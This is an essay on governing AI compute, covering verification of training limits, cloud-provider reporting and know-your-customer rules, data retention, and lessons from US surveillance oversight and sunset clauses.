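If the extra work is on monitored chips, the verifier can look for unexplained capacity. For example, it can fill a machine's memory with random data, then demand random pieces of it back within a very short time. A machine that answers correctly has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a few hundred chips. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking whether a data centre could be doing frontier training. The check relies on compartmentalization, a property that running finished models naturally has and frontier training can't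 have, so the developer doesn't need to reveal what the models are doing.

Finding chips in a secret data centre requires older methods, such as comparing chipmakers' sales with declared stocks, studying satellite images and monitoring electricity use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to work out how different layers of verification could support one another. They warn that combining mechanisms badly could create new vulnerabilities instead of covering weak points. The search for hidden chips also removes some of the privacy that cryptography provides, because a verifier that never sees a developer's training recipe will still want to know where every large cluster is and who owns it.

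### Whole-Lab Inspection

Governments may not want to wait for ideal technical methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of these were not yet feasible, but that physical inspection of data centres could often replace them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests a compromise in which inspectors can rule out a forbidden training run without learning what the developer is working on.

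*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) instead proposes very broad disclosure. Under its "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they would have no power to change anything.

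The main argument for letting inspectors read a company's internal records is speed. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so a company could just give inspectors access. Inspectors could also enforce rules that can't be checked by counting FLOPs, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

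They also think the loss of secrecy would be small, because AI companies already leak. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat, and a foreign government can bribe them or hack their computers. This is the weakest part of the case, because a spy gets fragments and risks being caught, while an inspector would have permanent, legal access to nearly everything. The country in the lead would lose the most, and the plan would need its agreement.

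Whole-Lab Inspection could probably start years before a system based on proofs. It also affects only a few companies and leaves everyone else's computers alone. But access to everyone's messages would make it very easy for a government to find its critics inside an AI company. Choussat and Khoja expect a slowdown to give the two countries time to develop more sophisticated verification. They don't say whether the inspectors would then give up their access.

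### Who chooses the statement?

A proof of inference can be valid even when the customer has not received the large model they paid for. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's structure but picks parameters that make it behave like a much smaller one.

The FLOP limit has a similar gap. Developers can make up for less training by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*. An ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴, so a developer could truthfully prove that it stayed below the limit and still have the dangerous ability. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) treats a proof as evidence about a precise calculation and leaves the decision about compliance to an auditor.

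Regulators would often prefer to know whether a model is dangerous, but that depends on expert judgment and experiments. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method can work for every claim of this kind, even if the verifier has plenty of time. In their example, a company says it has a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. The company can invent the results unless the verifier asks the laboratory about the molecule, and to ask, she has to know what the molecule is.

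If the laboratory signs its results, the company can get round this by proving that it holds signed passes for every test, without revealing the molecule. Similarly, an evaluator could test a secret model and sign the scores, and the developer could prove to a regulator that every score was below an agreed danger level. But the evaluator would see the model's answers, and everyone would depend on the evaluator's honesty.

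Cryptography doesn't restrict which statements a government may demand proof of. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design can also prove claims about training data, for instance that a public classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags less than a certain share of it. A regulator could use this to keep weapon-making instructions out of a model's training data, but a censor could also use it with a classifier that flags criticism of the government. The proof would be just as sound and reveal just as little about the rest of the data.

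## What should cloud providers report, and how long should it be kept?

Most of the cryptographic methods are years from use, but a regulator could already learn a lot about AI training from cloud providers' ordinary business records. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what records they keep.

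Cloud providers hold customers' names, addresses, payment details, login times and IP addresses, as well as records of chip rentals, power use and network traffic. Some also track how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't normally look at a customer's code, data or model.

These records reveal a lot about a customer's research, even without the code. Suppose a lab rents 2,000 chips from January to March and 20,000 from April. A rival who saw the bill could guess that the lab had finished its experiments and begun a large training run, and roughly when the new model would be ready. Traffic patterns would suggest how the lab divides the model among its machines.

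Providers can also use a customer's bill to calculate the most compute the customer could have used, which is the number of chips times their top speed times the hours rented. Actual use is lower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The customer can't easily falsify this maximum because the provider controls the machines.

### What did the 95% result measure?

A total of 10²⁶ FLOP could come from one huge training run, fifty smaller ones or running a popular chatbot. Workload classification uses software to guess which kind of work was done. Ansari cites 95% accuracy at identifying AI training, but the experiments behind that figure measured something else.

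In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues ran and labelled 3,430 neural network training jobs on a university supercomputer. The networks came from ten families with 26 variants. Software had to identify which network each chip was training from seven readings, including power, temperature and memory use. With one minute of data from the middle of each job, the best method was right 93% of the time. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), Weiss, McDonald and colleagues raised this to just over 95% by summarising the readings from the whole job.

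The labelled data contained no climate simulations, so the test didn't show whether the software could tell them from AI training. The test was also fairly easy. Many jobs used several chips, and the researchers seem to have divided the data by chip, so the software could be trained on one chip's data and tested on another's from the same job. Nobody tried to disguise their jobs, and the jobs were tiny compared with a frontier training run.

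Heim and colleagues mention other studies that sorted different kinds of supercomputer work about as accurately, some from power use alone. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If 20 out of 10,000 jobs are reportable, software that is wrong 5% of the time will correctly flag 19 jobs and wrongly flag about 500, so a provider would need to ask questions before reporting anyone.

Another signal is whether a model's parameters are changing in memory, which Scher and Thiergart suggest checking because training has to change the parameters. That would probably be more reliable, but the provider would have to monitor the customer's memory.

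The MIT result is more worrying for privacy than useful for detection. Anyone with access to a provider's chip readings might be able to tell what kind of model a customer is training, which is often a trade secret.

### Where did KYC for compute come from?

Microsoft suggested know-your-customer (KYC) rules for powerful AI in 2023, borrowing the idea from banking. Egan and Heim developed it into a detailed proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They would set the threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

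The checks could cover directors, senior managers and anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, and record details such as their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. The provider would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, being on a sanctions list, requesting far more compute than leading models use, and having board members with "significant ties" to a country of concern.

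That last sign is the easiest to abuse because the government would write the profile, and "significant ties" could describe an exiled newspaper or many university laboratories in California. A FLOP threshold leaves officials much less room to choose their targets.

Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to domestic customers and give providers a role in enforcement. They suggest that regulators could see high-level usage figures on request, while the details stay with the provider unless an investigation or court case requires them. This gives less protection than it seems to, because a government can usually demand the details later, sometimes in secret, unless the provider has already deleted them.

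### The US rules since 2023

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024. According to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, the rule would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to run identification programmes covering every foreign customer, however small. Providers would have had to keep the identity records for two years after an account closed or was last used.

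The identity checks rested on an order that President Trump issued in January 2021, so they could have survived the revocation of Biden's order in January 2025. But Commerce appears never to have finished the rule.

In November 2026 Commerce took a different approach when its export-control bureau announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers in third countries (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre with advanced chips if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence.

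The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need just over a year to reach even the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Data centres will need to find out who ultimately owns their customers and add up how much compute customers from embargoed countries use, although this isn't a know-your-customer (KYC) law and doesn't require anyone to report a training run. US export rules generally require companies to keep their records for five years. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but the bill does not appear to have become law.

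### Three limits on data

Three principles from data-protection law would make any of these schemes harder to abuse. Data minimisation means collecting only what a stated purpose requires. Purpose limitation means not using the data for anything else. A retention limit is a date by which the holder must delete the data.

Recording as little as possible is the strongest protection against operator capture, because a hostile government that ignores its promises about how it will use records still can't search records that were never made.

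The European Union's Data Retention Directive of 2006 lacked such limits. It made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for a period that each government could set between 6 and 24 months. The companies did not have to keep the content of calls or messages, much as cloud providers do not keep a customer's code.

The EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down in April 2014. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, but they found that the directive went much further than necessary:

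- It covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any crime.
- It set no objective limits on which officials could see the data or why, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access first.
- It applied the same range of retention periods to every type of data, without asking how useful each type was.
- It did not do enough to prevent abuse or to make companies destroy the data when the period ended.

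The court also pointed out that records of a person's contacts and movements, taken together, can reveal their habits and relationships. Chip-hours, traffic and power readings can similarly reveal a research programme when combined.

The first objection would not apply to a scheme that covered only customers near 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would have applied to the 2024 US proposal. The other three apply to almost any scheme. In 2020 the court did allow governments to order general retention for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security. A government could describe advanced AI as such a threat.

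### What do banks report?

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and anything that looks suspicious. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports, together about 70,000 a day. Banks must keep copies for five years.

Investigators seem to use only a small share of suspicious-activity reports. In a 2018 study of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and banks have an interest in showing that the reports are useless. But it does suggest that most of the 4.6 million reports concern people whom nobody ends up investigating.

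Penalties help explain the volume of reports. Egan and Heim recount that banks largely ignored the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston caused a sharp rise in reports. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a criminal but loses little if it reports an innocent customer. Cloud providers would have the same incentive to over-report if the law required them to report whatever seemed suspicious.

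The cash threshold also shows how inflation can widen a mandate that uses a fixed dollar threshold. It dates from the 1970s, when $10,000 was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, and nobody adjusted it over the next fifty years. But agencies don't always get the extra data they ask for. In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

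### A customer approaches 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a start-up rents 20,000 H100s from a cloud provider and runs them at 40% of their top speed. It will reach 50% of 10²⁶ FLOP on day 73, 80% on day 117, and the full amount on day 146. The provider could send the government either its full usage log or a single alert on day 117. The table compares these two options and proposes when the provider should delete its own records.

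| Field | Full usage log | Threshold alert | When the provider deletes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Owners, managers, home addresses, payment details | Company name and one contact | Identity documents once checked, company name after 3 years |
| Chips rented | Type, number and location for every hour | Nothing | 6 months |
| Compute used | Hourly total for each job | "Above 80% of 10²⁶ FLOP" | Hourly totals after 6 months, monthly totals after 3 years |
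| Network | Layout and traffic between machines | Nothing | 90 days |
| Power and chip readings | Every reading | Nothing | 30 days |
| Logins | Times and IP addresses | Nothing | 90 days |
| Purpose | Description of the project | "Training" or "other" | 3 years |

If the provider took seven readings from each chip every second, the log would contain about 1.8 trillion readings by day 146, while the alert would be a few sentences long. A hostile official could use the log to follow the start-up's research week by week, but would learn from the alert only that the company was probably training something large.

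Retention periods differ because some data loses its value much faster than other data. Chip readings reveal the most about a customer's methods, and a provider rarely needs them after it has fixed a fault or checked what kind of job was running. A monthly total reveals very little, so the provider can safely keep it longer. The government could delete the alert two years after the run ended, unless it had opened an inquiry.

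If the alert led to an inquiry, a judge could act before the deletion dates and order the provider to preserve that customer's records. The start-up might reply that it had trained fifty small models, and show the inspector enough of the log to prove it.

Alerts are reliable only if providers report honestly, and Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has a strong incentive to help it hide a run. Inspectors would therefore need to visit providers and compare a few customers' hourly records with the totals, or ask for a zero-knowledge proof of the totals.

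### Does deletion help people who split their work?

The main objection to short retention is that investigators often don't know which records they need until much later. A dangerous model might appear a year after its training ended, and a developer that broke the rules has no reason to keep records of its own. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records partly so that, after an accident, investigators can trace who was responsible.

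A 2011 European Commission review found that about 90% of the telephone and internet data that officials requested was no more than six months old, which suggests that most investigations need only recent data. But training runs, unlike phone calls, can last for months, and the harm may come long afterwards. Six months is therefore probably too short for some compute records, so providers should keep the monthly totals for three years.

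Splitting is harder to deal with. Bank customers broke up large cash deposits to stay under $10,000, and Congress made that a crime. If the start-up used five cloud providers one after another, each would see 20,000 chips for 29 days and only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, well below the 50% warning. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers watch the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer renting 20,000 chips is worth asking about even if it leaves after a month.

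If the start-up used all five at once, neither the rate nor the total would stand out at any one provider, so the providers would have to compare records. For this, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They also want guidance on antitrust law, which competitors can violate by sharing information.

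None of this works if the start-up opens the five accounts through five shell companies. In considering how to verify a treaty, Scher and Thiergart assume that all of a cloud provider's customers might secretly be working for one actor. Egan and Heim hoped a new federal register of company owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register.

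Keeping every log for five years wouldn't expose the shell companies either, because without a tip the five customers would look unrelated. But if a whistleblower came forward after eight months, investigators would want to know whether the five clusters had been exchanging data, and under the schedule in the table those traffic records would be gone.

The best compromise is probably to keep a little more data about a few large customers. For each customer renting more than 1,000 chips at once, providers could record how much data it sends to each other cloud provider per day, and keep those daily totals for two years. This would be enough to show that five clusters had worked together, without revealing what they were training. A developer could stay below the threshold by renting chips in groups of 900, but would then need more than a hundred shell companies to assemble 100,000 chips, and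 each additional company would make a leak more likely.

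## What does secret surveillance teach about overseeing the overseers?

A compute agency would need a judge's approval to see more than a short alert about a customer. This requirement protects the customer only if the judge knows what the agency is doing. The United States has used a similar arrangement since 1978 to supervise intelligence agencies that secretly collect data from telephone and internet companies. Leaks, lawsuits and declassified court opinions have made it the best-documented case of its kind.

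### A court that usually hears one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court after learning that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the court began with seven district judges, whom the Chief Justice chose for single seven-year terms. It now has eleven. The judges keep their lifetime district judgeships, so a president who dislikes a ruling cannot dismiss them.

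The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets behind closed doors, and usually only the government's lawyers attend. Police also seek ordinary search warrants without the other side present, but the defendant can challenge the warrant if the case reaches trial. Most people under intelligence surveillance never find out about it. Between 1979 and 2012, the court rejected 11 of almost 34,000 applications. That count understates how often the judges objected, because government lawyers often rewrite or withdraw an application when the court raises doubts. In three months of 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially.

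Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside advisers with security clearances (amici curiae, or friends of the court). The court normally has to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and a 2024 law extended this to every annual review of the largest programme. The advisers have had some effect. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, gives an example from 2025. Advisers warned that a new programme against drug trafficking would expose more information about Americans when the National Security Agency (NSA) screened foreign travellers, and the government tightened its limits on sharing that information.

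An adviser has no client and no right to appeal. The 2024 law lets a few senior members of Congress attend hearings, but Justice Department procedures forbid them to take notes and limit what they can tell their colleagues.

### How one word came to cover every phone call

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted a very broad reading of "relevant", under which all Americans' phone records qualified because some would concern terrorists and analysts could find those only by searching through the rest. Phone companies then gave the NSA daily records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

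The judges renewed the order about every 90 days, more than 30 times, before any of them wrote an opinion explaining why it was lawful. That opinion came in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders to the press.

As a safeguard, the court had allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's records with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met that test. The NSA had done this since the programme began. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively", yet the court let the collection continue under tighter supervision.

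Publicity did more to restrain the programme than the court had. In January 2014 a majority of the oversight board concluded that the statute did not authorise the programme, and the board found no terrorism investigation whose outcome the records had changed. In May 2015 a federal appeals court also rejected the government's reading of "relevant". A few weeks later, Congress banned bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, which would answer requests about specific numbers. The same law created the panel of advisers and required officials to review important opinions for publication.

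The phrase "significant ties," which might be used to mark a cloud customer as high-risk, is at least as vague as "relevant." An agency could stretch it just as far if nobody outside the courtroom knew how the agency was interpreting it.

### The Section 702 record

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from US companies without a warrant for each target. Instead, a court approves the rules once a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 targets in 2025. Because foreigners write to Americans, the resulting database also contains Americans' messages. The FBI may search part of it for an American's name, phone number or email address only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

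The table shows how four problems with these searches came to light.

| Problem | Who found it | Correction | Ruling made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI searches for Americans without a proper reason | Justice Department reviewers, before the court's ruling of October 2018 | New software default in summer 2021 | October 2019 |
| More than 278,000 improper searches | The government's own reviewers, before the ruling of April 2022 | Several changes from 2021 | May 2023 |
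| An FBI filter that left no record of searches, in use since 2014 | Justice Department reviewers, August 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 |
| Similar tools at several agencies | Not publicly known; the court ruled in March 2026 | Under appeal | Still secret in December 2026 |

In the first case, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2019) found that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, violated the statute and the Constitution. The 278,000 figure comes from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, whose summary of the 2022 opinion mentions searches connected with the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists other improper searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

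The court has no investigators of its own, so it learned of most violations from the government itself. The Justice Department's reviewers deserve credit for this, but before 2023 they visited some smaller FBI offices only once every four years.

A change in software seems to have helped more than repeated instructions. Until 2021 the FBI's system searched Section 702 data automatically unless the agent opted out. After the FBI reversed the default, searches for Americans fell from about 3.2 million in the first half of that year to 223,000 in the second. The drop exaggerates the effect, because one user's searches for victims of a Russian hacking campaign made up nearly all of those in the first half. The FBI later counted distinct search terms instead, and that total fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

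In the year after Congress tightened the rules in April 2024, 98.66% of these searches complied. An FBI supervisor or lawyer now approves almost every one in advance, and FBI and Justice Department auditors both check it afterwards. PCLOB's staff heard that some agents avoid legitimate searches because they dislike the paperwork and fear punishment for mistakes, so the FBI may have missed some useful intelligence as compliance improved.

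The 98.66% covers only the searches the FBI identified. Auditors worked from the FBI's logs, and the filter created none. The filter let an agent choose someone from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read that person's messages without recording a reason or getting approval. PCLOB's staff think this did little harm, because an earlier search had nearly always found the same messages. The Brennan Center replies that nobody can know how many searches of Americans there were in 2024. The staff are probably right that agents saw few additional messages, but an agent could start with a lawful search about a foreigner and then use the filter to single out an American, which is when the approval rule was supposed to apply.

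The American Prospect (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the FISA Court ordered agencies on 17 March 2026 to redesign tools that analysts use to sort messages. The government is appealing, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Officials had 180 days to publish the ruling. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they missed the deadline in September. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the ruling's release on 24 November, while Congress was still debating whether to renew Section 702, which had lapsed in June.

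FBI searches about politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told PCLOB that operational need and better training were the likely reasons, but that it had not formally studied the increase, which still needs a full explanation.

### A watchdog without a quorum

Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. They can read classified files, question officials and publish recommendations, but they cannot stop a programme.

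In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left only Beth Williams, two short of a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued. In May 2025 Judge Walton, who had criticised the NSA in 2009, ruled their removal unlawful, and the government appealed. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to protect the board in November 2026.

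Their prospects look poor. In June the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The Court has protected a Federal Reserve governor for now, but the board has a weaker claim to special treatment than the Fed does, and the board's statute never expressly limited the president's power to remove members.

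The board's staff could publish their 2026 report because the full board had approved the project in December 2024. The report praises the programme and finds that the recent reforms are working. In 2023, a three-member majority had wanted searches for Americans to require court approval, and Williams dissented. The 2026 report may be more favourable simply because the FBI's record has improved, but outsiders have less reason to trust even an accurate report when a president has dismissed most of the overseers.

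### What can a company tell its customers?

A company that receives secret demands knows how much data the government is taking from it, but a gag order can stop it from telling anyone. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records from a phone or internet company without a judge's approval, and can forbid the company to mention the letter. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider in New York, received one in 2004 and sued. The gag kept him from identifying himself publicly until 2010, and a court lifted the rest of it in 2015.

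The rules have improved since then. A company can now make the government justify a gag to a judge, and the FBI has to reconsider each one when the investigation closes, or three years after it began. Companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive, but only in ranges such as 0–499 for a half-year. Twitter tried for almost a decade to win the right to publish exact figures, but failed.

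Gag orders also affect cloud customers in ordinary criminal cases. In 2016 Microsoft sued over nearly 2,600 secrecy orders it had received in 18 months. More than two-thirds of them had no end date. Microsoft dropped the case the next year, after the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most orders to one year.

Secrecy also makes it hard to sue. In early 2013, before the Snowden leaks, the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to the law that created Section 702. As The Nation's *How the Government Misled the Supreme Court on Warrantless Wiretapping* recounts, the government argued that the magazine and its fellow plaintiffs had no standing. They could not prove that anyone had intercepted their messages, since only the government knew.

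### Two stolen wiretapping systems

Modern telephone exchanges contain software that lets police with a warrant copy a suspect's calls. Vodafone Greece's exchanges had this software, but the company had not bought the separate program for managing and recording wiretaps. From about August 2004, intruders used hidden code to activate the interception software and tap about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and several ministers. The exchanges sent copies of the calls to prepaid mobile phones.

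These wiretaps had no warrant, and Vodafone had no list of active wiretaps that would have exposed them. Engineers found the code in March 2005 only because the intruders had bungled an update, which caused text messages to fail. Vodafone removed the code within days, which alerted whoever was listening. Investigators also lacked some of the exchange's access logs because the company had kept them for only a few days to save space. No court has established who was responsible.

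Twenty years later, Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into at least nine American carriers. Since 1994, the law has required carriers to make their networks ready for wiretaps. The hackers stole call records, listened in on some people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service with that information could work out which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

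The Greek case is the most relevant to hardware. Vodafone was not using the interception function, but the intruders could still switch it on, just as a thief could use a remote off-switch that a chipmaker had built in and promised never to use. The Salt Typhoon case is more relevant to reporting. A foreign government could use a register of large training runs to learn which companies to break into, which is another reason to store short alerts rather than full usage logs.

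### What should a compute-reporting law copy?

When an agency asks a judge for a customer's full usage log, someone should argue against the request. Usually the customer could send its own lawyer, since it already knows what it is training. But if the agency suspects shell companies, a warning might lead them to destroy evidence. The judge should then appoint a lawyer who can see the agency's evidence, must argue for the customer and can appeal.

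The court should publish any new interpretation of the law, with names and trade secrets removed. A deadline for publishing is weak without a penalty, as the secret ruling of March 2026 shows. The law could instead bar an agency from relying on an interpretation until the public can read it.

Providers should publish the exact number of alerts, of full logs handed over and of customers affected. The public would learn nothing from a range of 0–499 in a scheme with a few dozen customers. But with so few customers, an exact figure might reveal who was training a large model, so it would be sensible to delay publication by six months.

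The agency should also tell a customer that it has read the customer's full log, perhaps 90 days afterwards. A judge could postpone the notice if an investigation is still under way, but only for a fixed period and after hearing new reasons. The notice would give the customer the proof that the plaintiffs in 2013 lacked.

The agency should not be able to edit the record of its own searches. Each entry in the log could include the hash of the entry before it, and the provider, the agency and the court could each keep a copy. If an official changed an entry from March, every later hash would be wrong and the copies would no longer match. This would not catch a search that the software never recorded, which was the problem with the FBI's filter. Leaving the data with the provider would help, because the agency would have to send it each request and the provider would keep its own count. These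 access records reveal little about customers, so providers can keep them for years.

Finding an overseer whom the president cannot dismiss is harder. After the June ruling, Congress cannot do it just by creating another independent commission whose members serve fixed terms. Judges are one option, because they still have life tenure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is another, because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them. The office could inspect a compute agency and report abuses, but it could not order the agency to stop.

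### Compute customers can fight back

A reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably cover a few dozen companies rather than 350,000 people. Most of these companies would know about the reports and have lawyers, money and allies in Congress. Secrecy would rarely be necessary, since a developer already knows about its own training run.

Companies can win even in the surveillance court. In 2022 one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, persuaded the court that Section 702 did not cover its kind of business, and it won again on appeal. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of covered businesses to include many more with access to communications equipment. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, called this a "radical expansion" in testimony to Congress. The government told PCLOB that it has applied the new definition narrowly, as it had promised Congress, but the wording allows a much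 broader application.

The same resources could help a reckless developer delay an inspection for months. Some customers would be in much the same position as the targets of surveillance. An exiled newspaper or a small foreign laboratory may not be able to afford a lawsuit in Washington, and the warrant requirement that reformers want for Section 702 searches would protect only Americans.

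## Do expiry dates and independent audits keep an overseer within its mandate?

A newspaper that cannot afford a lawsuit needs protections that don't depend on one. An overseer whose powers expire must ask for them again even if nobody has complained, and a regular audit can uncover abuses that the victims never hear about.

A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Its technical counterpart is a credential or firmware rule that stops working on a set date, like the expiring FlexHEG updates. In both cases, the effect depends mostly on what happens if nobody acts before the date.

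### Does the oversight lapse, or do the chips stop?

| What expires | What happens if nobody renews it | Who gains from a deadlock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency's legal powers | Cloud providers can stop reporting | Anyone who wants oversight gone |
| The agency's signing key | Chips ignore the agency's orders and keep running | Anyone who wants oversight gone |
| A chip's licence | The chip slows down or stops | Whoever signs licences |
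| A chip's licence, with a protected baseline | Small groups of chips keep running, but large clusters stop | Whoever signs licences, but only against large developers |

If chips stop working unless their licences are renewed, the operator that renews them has leverage over everyone, including the legislators who supervise it. Suppose an agency's director is facing an awkward inquiry and every data centre's licence expires on Friday. The director could warn that renewals may be late because the staff who sign them are busy answering the inquiry's questions, and few legislators would then press on.

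Stopping by default also makes accidents more damaging. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for more than 30 million people in Britain for most of a day. If a chip needs a new licence every week and each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chip has about a 5% chance of stopping at least once in a given year.

If oversight expires unless it is renewed, its opponents can end it by delaying the renewal. In July 2023 the US House voted 409 to 1 to renew a programme under which federal inspectors checked security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical facilities. One senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, so the programme expired, and Congress had still not revived it two years later. A law that let court-appointed prosecutors investigate senior US officials expired in 1992, was revived, and expired for good in 1999, by which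 time the investigations had angered both parties.

The legal and technical defaults can also conflict. If an agency's legal powers lapse while chips still need its licences, the agency can't lawfully sign any, so legislators who only wanted to end licensing would shut down the industry. Designers could avoid this by putting an end date on the licensing requirement. After that date, a chip would run without a licence unless it had received an extension signed with a key that the legislature, not the agency, controls.

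Such a chip needs a reliable clock, because its owner has a reason to set the clock forward to the day oversight ends. The usage allowance in Petrie's licence design, which Ansari rates as still needing research and development, is measured in computation instead of days. An H100 running nonstop at 40% of its top speed would use up an allowance of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in about three months, but one that was idle half the time would take six. A usage allowance therefore works for a licence but is poorly suited to a sunset, because the agency's power would end at different times on different chips.

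When an overseer has a power as strong as stopping chips, letting its oversight lapse by default is probably safer against capture, although it helps a reckless developer with allies in the legislature. Milder powers could last longer. For example, the power to license chips could expire after two years and the duty to send threshold alerts after ten.

### The record of two surveillance powers

Section 215, the power behind the NSA's phone records programme, and Section 702, which covers foreigners' messages, both had expiry dates from the start.

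| Power and deadline | What Congress did | Important changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 215, December 2005 | Two short extensions, then renewal to 2009 | Companies could challenge orders in court, and an inspector general had to audit the power's use |
| 215, December 2009 | Two extensions, to February 2011 | None |
| 215, February 2011 | Short extension, then renewal to June 2015 | None |
| 215, June 2015 | Lapse of about a day, then renewal to December 2019 | Ban on bulk collection |
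| 215, December 2019 | Extension to March 2020, then lapse | The power ended, except for older cases |
| 702, December 2012 | Renewal to 2017 | None |
| 702, December 2017 | Short extension, then renewal to 2023 | The FBI needed a court order to read search results in some criminal cases |
| 702, December 2023 | Short extension, then renewal to April 2026 | Tighter rules for FBI searches, but more companies covered |
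| 702, April 2026 | Short extensions, then lapse in June | None so far |

The three deadlines that changed nothing important all came before the Snowden leaks of June 2013. A deadline is no use if the people voting don't know what they are renewing, and many of the legislators voting had little idea that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk throughout that time. The Justice Department had written a paper about the programme for members of Congress, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee didn't pass it on to the rest of the House.

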